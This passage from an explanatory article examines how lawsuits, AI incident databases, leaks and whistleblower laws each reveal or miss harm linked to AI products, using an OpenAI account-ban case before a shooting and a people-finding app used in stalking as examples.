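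Lawsuits also give a distorted picture of how often harm happens. Bond reports that before the September complaints, NPR had counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. That total leaves out attacks that police prevented after a company's report, and victims who never learned that AI was involved. The woman whose former partner traced her with the people-finding app could sue the app firm only if someone, perhaps a detective, told her how he had found her.

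### How incident databases collect cases

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many companies and countries. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a public website, and most submissions are news articles. Editors check the submissions and group those about the same event under a numbered incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses software to scan the world's news for events involving AI and sort them into categories. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have.

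Both rely mainly on journalists, so they miss harm that journalists don't report or don't connect to AI. A local newspaper might report the attack on the former partner as an ordinary assault, without mentioning an app. Harm is also less likely to appear if it happens in places with few reporters, or is reported in languages that the editors and software handle poorly. A rise in the number of entries may mean that AI is causing more harm or that newspapers have become more interested in it. Neither collection can give a rate of harm, because neither has a total number of users.

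The databases rarely show what a company knew, because reporters rarely find out. The flag on Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 might have qualified as a hazard at the time, but nobody outside OpenAI had heard of it. The AI Incident Database now has an entry on the case, and the entry includes the internal debate only because the Journal's sources described it.

Several reports on one incident can also look like independent confirmation when they are not. One news report in the AI Incident Database repeats the families' claims about OpenAI's motives. Its source was the broadcaster Global News, whose own source was the complaint. The claims are still allegations that no court has tested.

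The entries are much better evidence that a type of harm was foreseeable, because they are public and any developer can search them for earlier cases like those its own product might cause.

### Leaks and protection for whistleblowers

The Journal's sources made the debate inside OpenAI public within weeks of the shooting, while the lawsuits took about ten months to produce even part of the chat logs. Without the leak, the families might not have known that OpenAI had made a decision they could sue over.

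Leaks have their own bias. Employees who had wanted to call the police had more reason to talk after the shooting than colleagues who had disagreed, and readers cannot see the documents or question the sources. OpenAI confirmed the ban and the decision not to refer, which makes those parts reliable. Accounts of how alarmed the staff were, and how many of them favoured a referral, still depend on anonymous sources.

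A named insider is easier to assess but may know less about the case. Bond interviewed Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a non-profit that studies AI risks. Marple said the only people examining the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". He is a useful witness on how the team worked, but he was describing a general problem, and nothing in the interview suggests he had seen Van Rootselaar's file.

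The law would have done little to protect an employee who wanted to speak up. California's SB 53, which took effect only in January 2026, covers staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, but not when they report it to journalists or foreign police. Unless the employee is reporting a breach of the act, the danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which excludes a shooting like this one.

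Older California law protects employees who tell the authorities about suspected lawbreaking. But if OpenAI is right that it had no duty to warn anyone, its silence was legal, and an employee who objected may have had nothing unlawful to report. EU rules protect some people who go to the press, for example when official channels have failed, but they too cover only breaches of the law. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough because many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated.

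Employees of smaller companies have even fewer options. Someone at the people-finding firm might notice a customer searching for the same woman every night and find that managers refuse to close the account. SB 53 does not cover the firm, because it did not develop the model. A newspaper would probably take little interest until someone was hurt.
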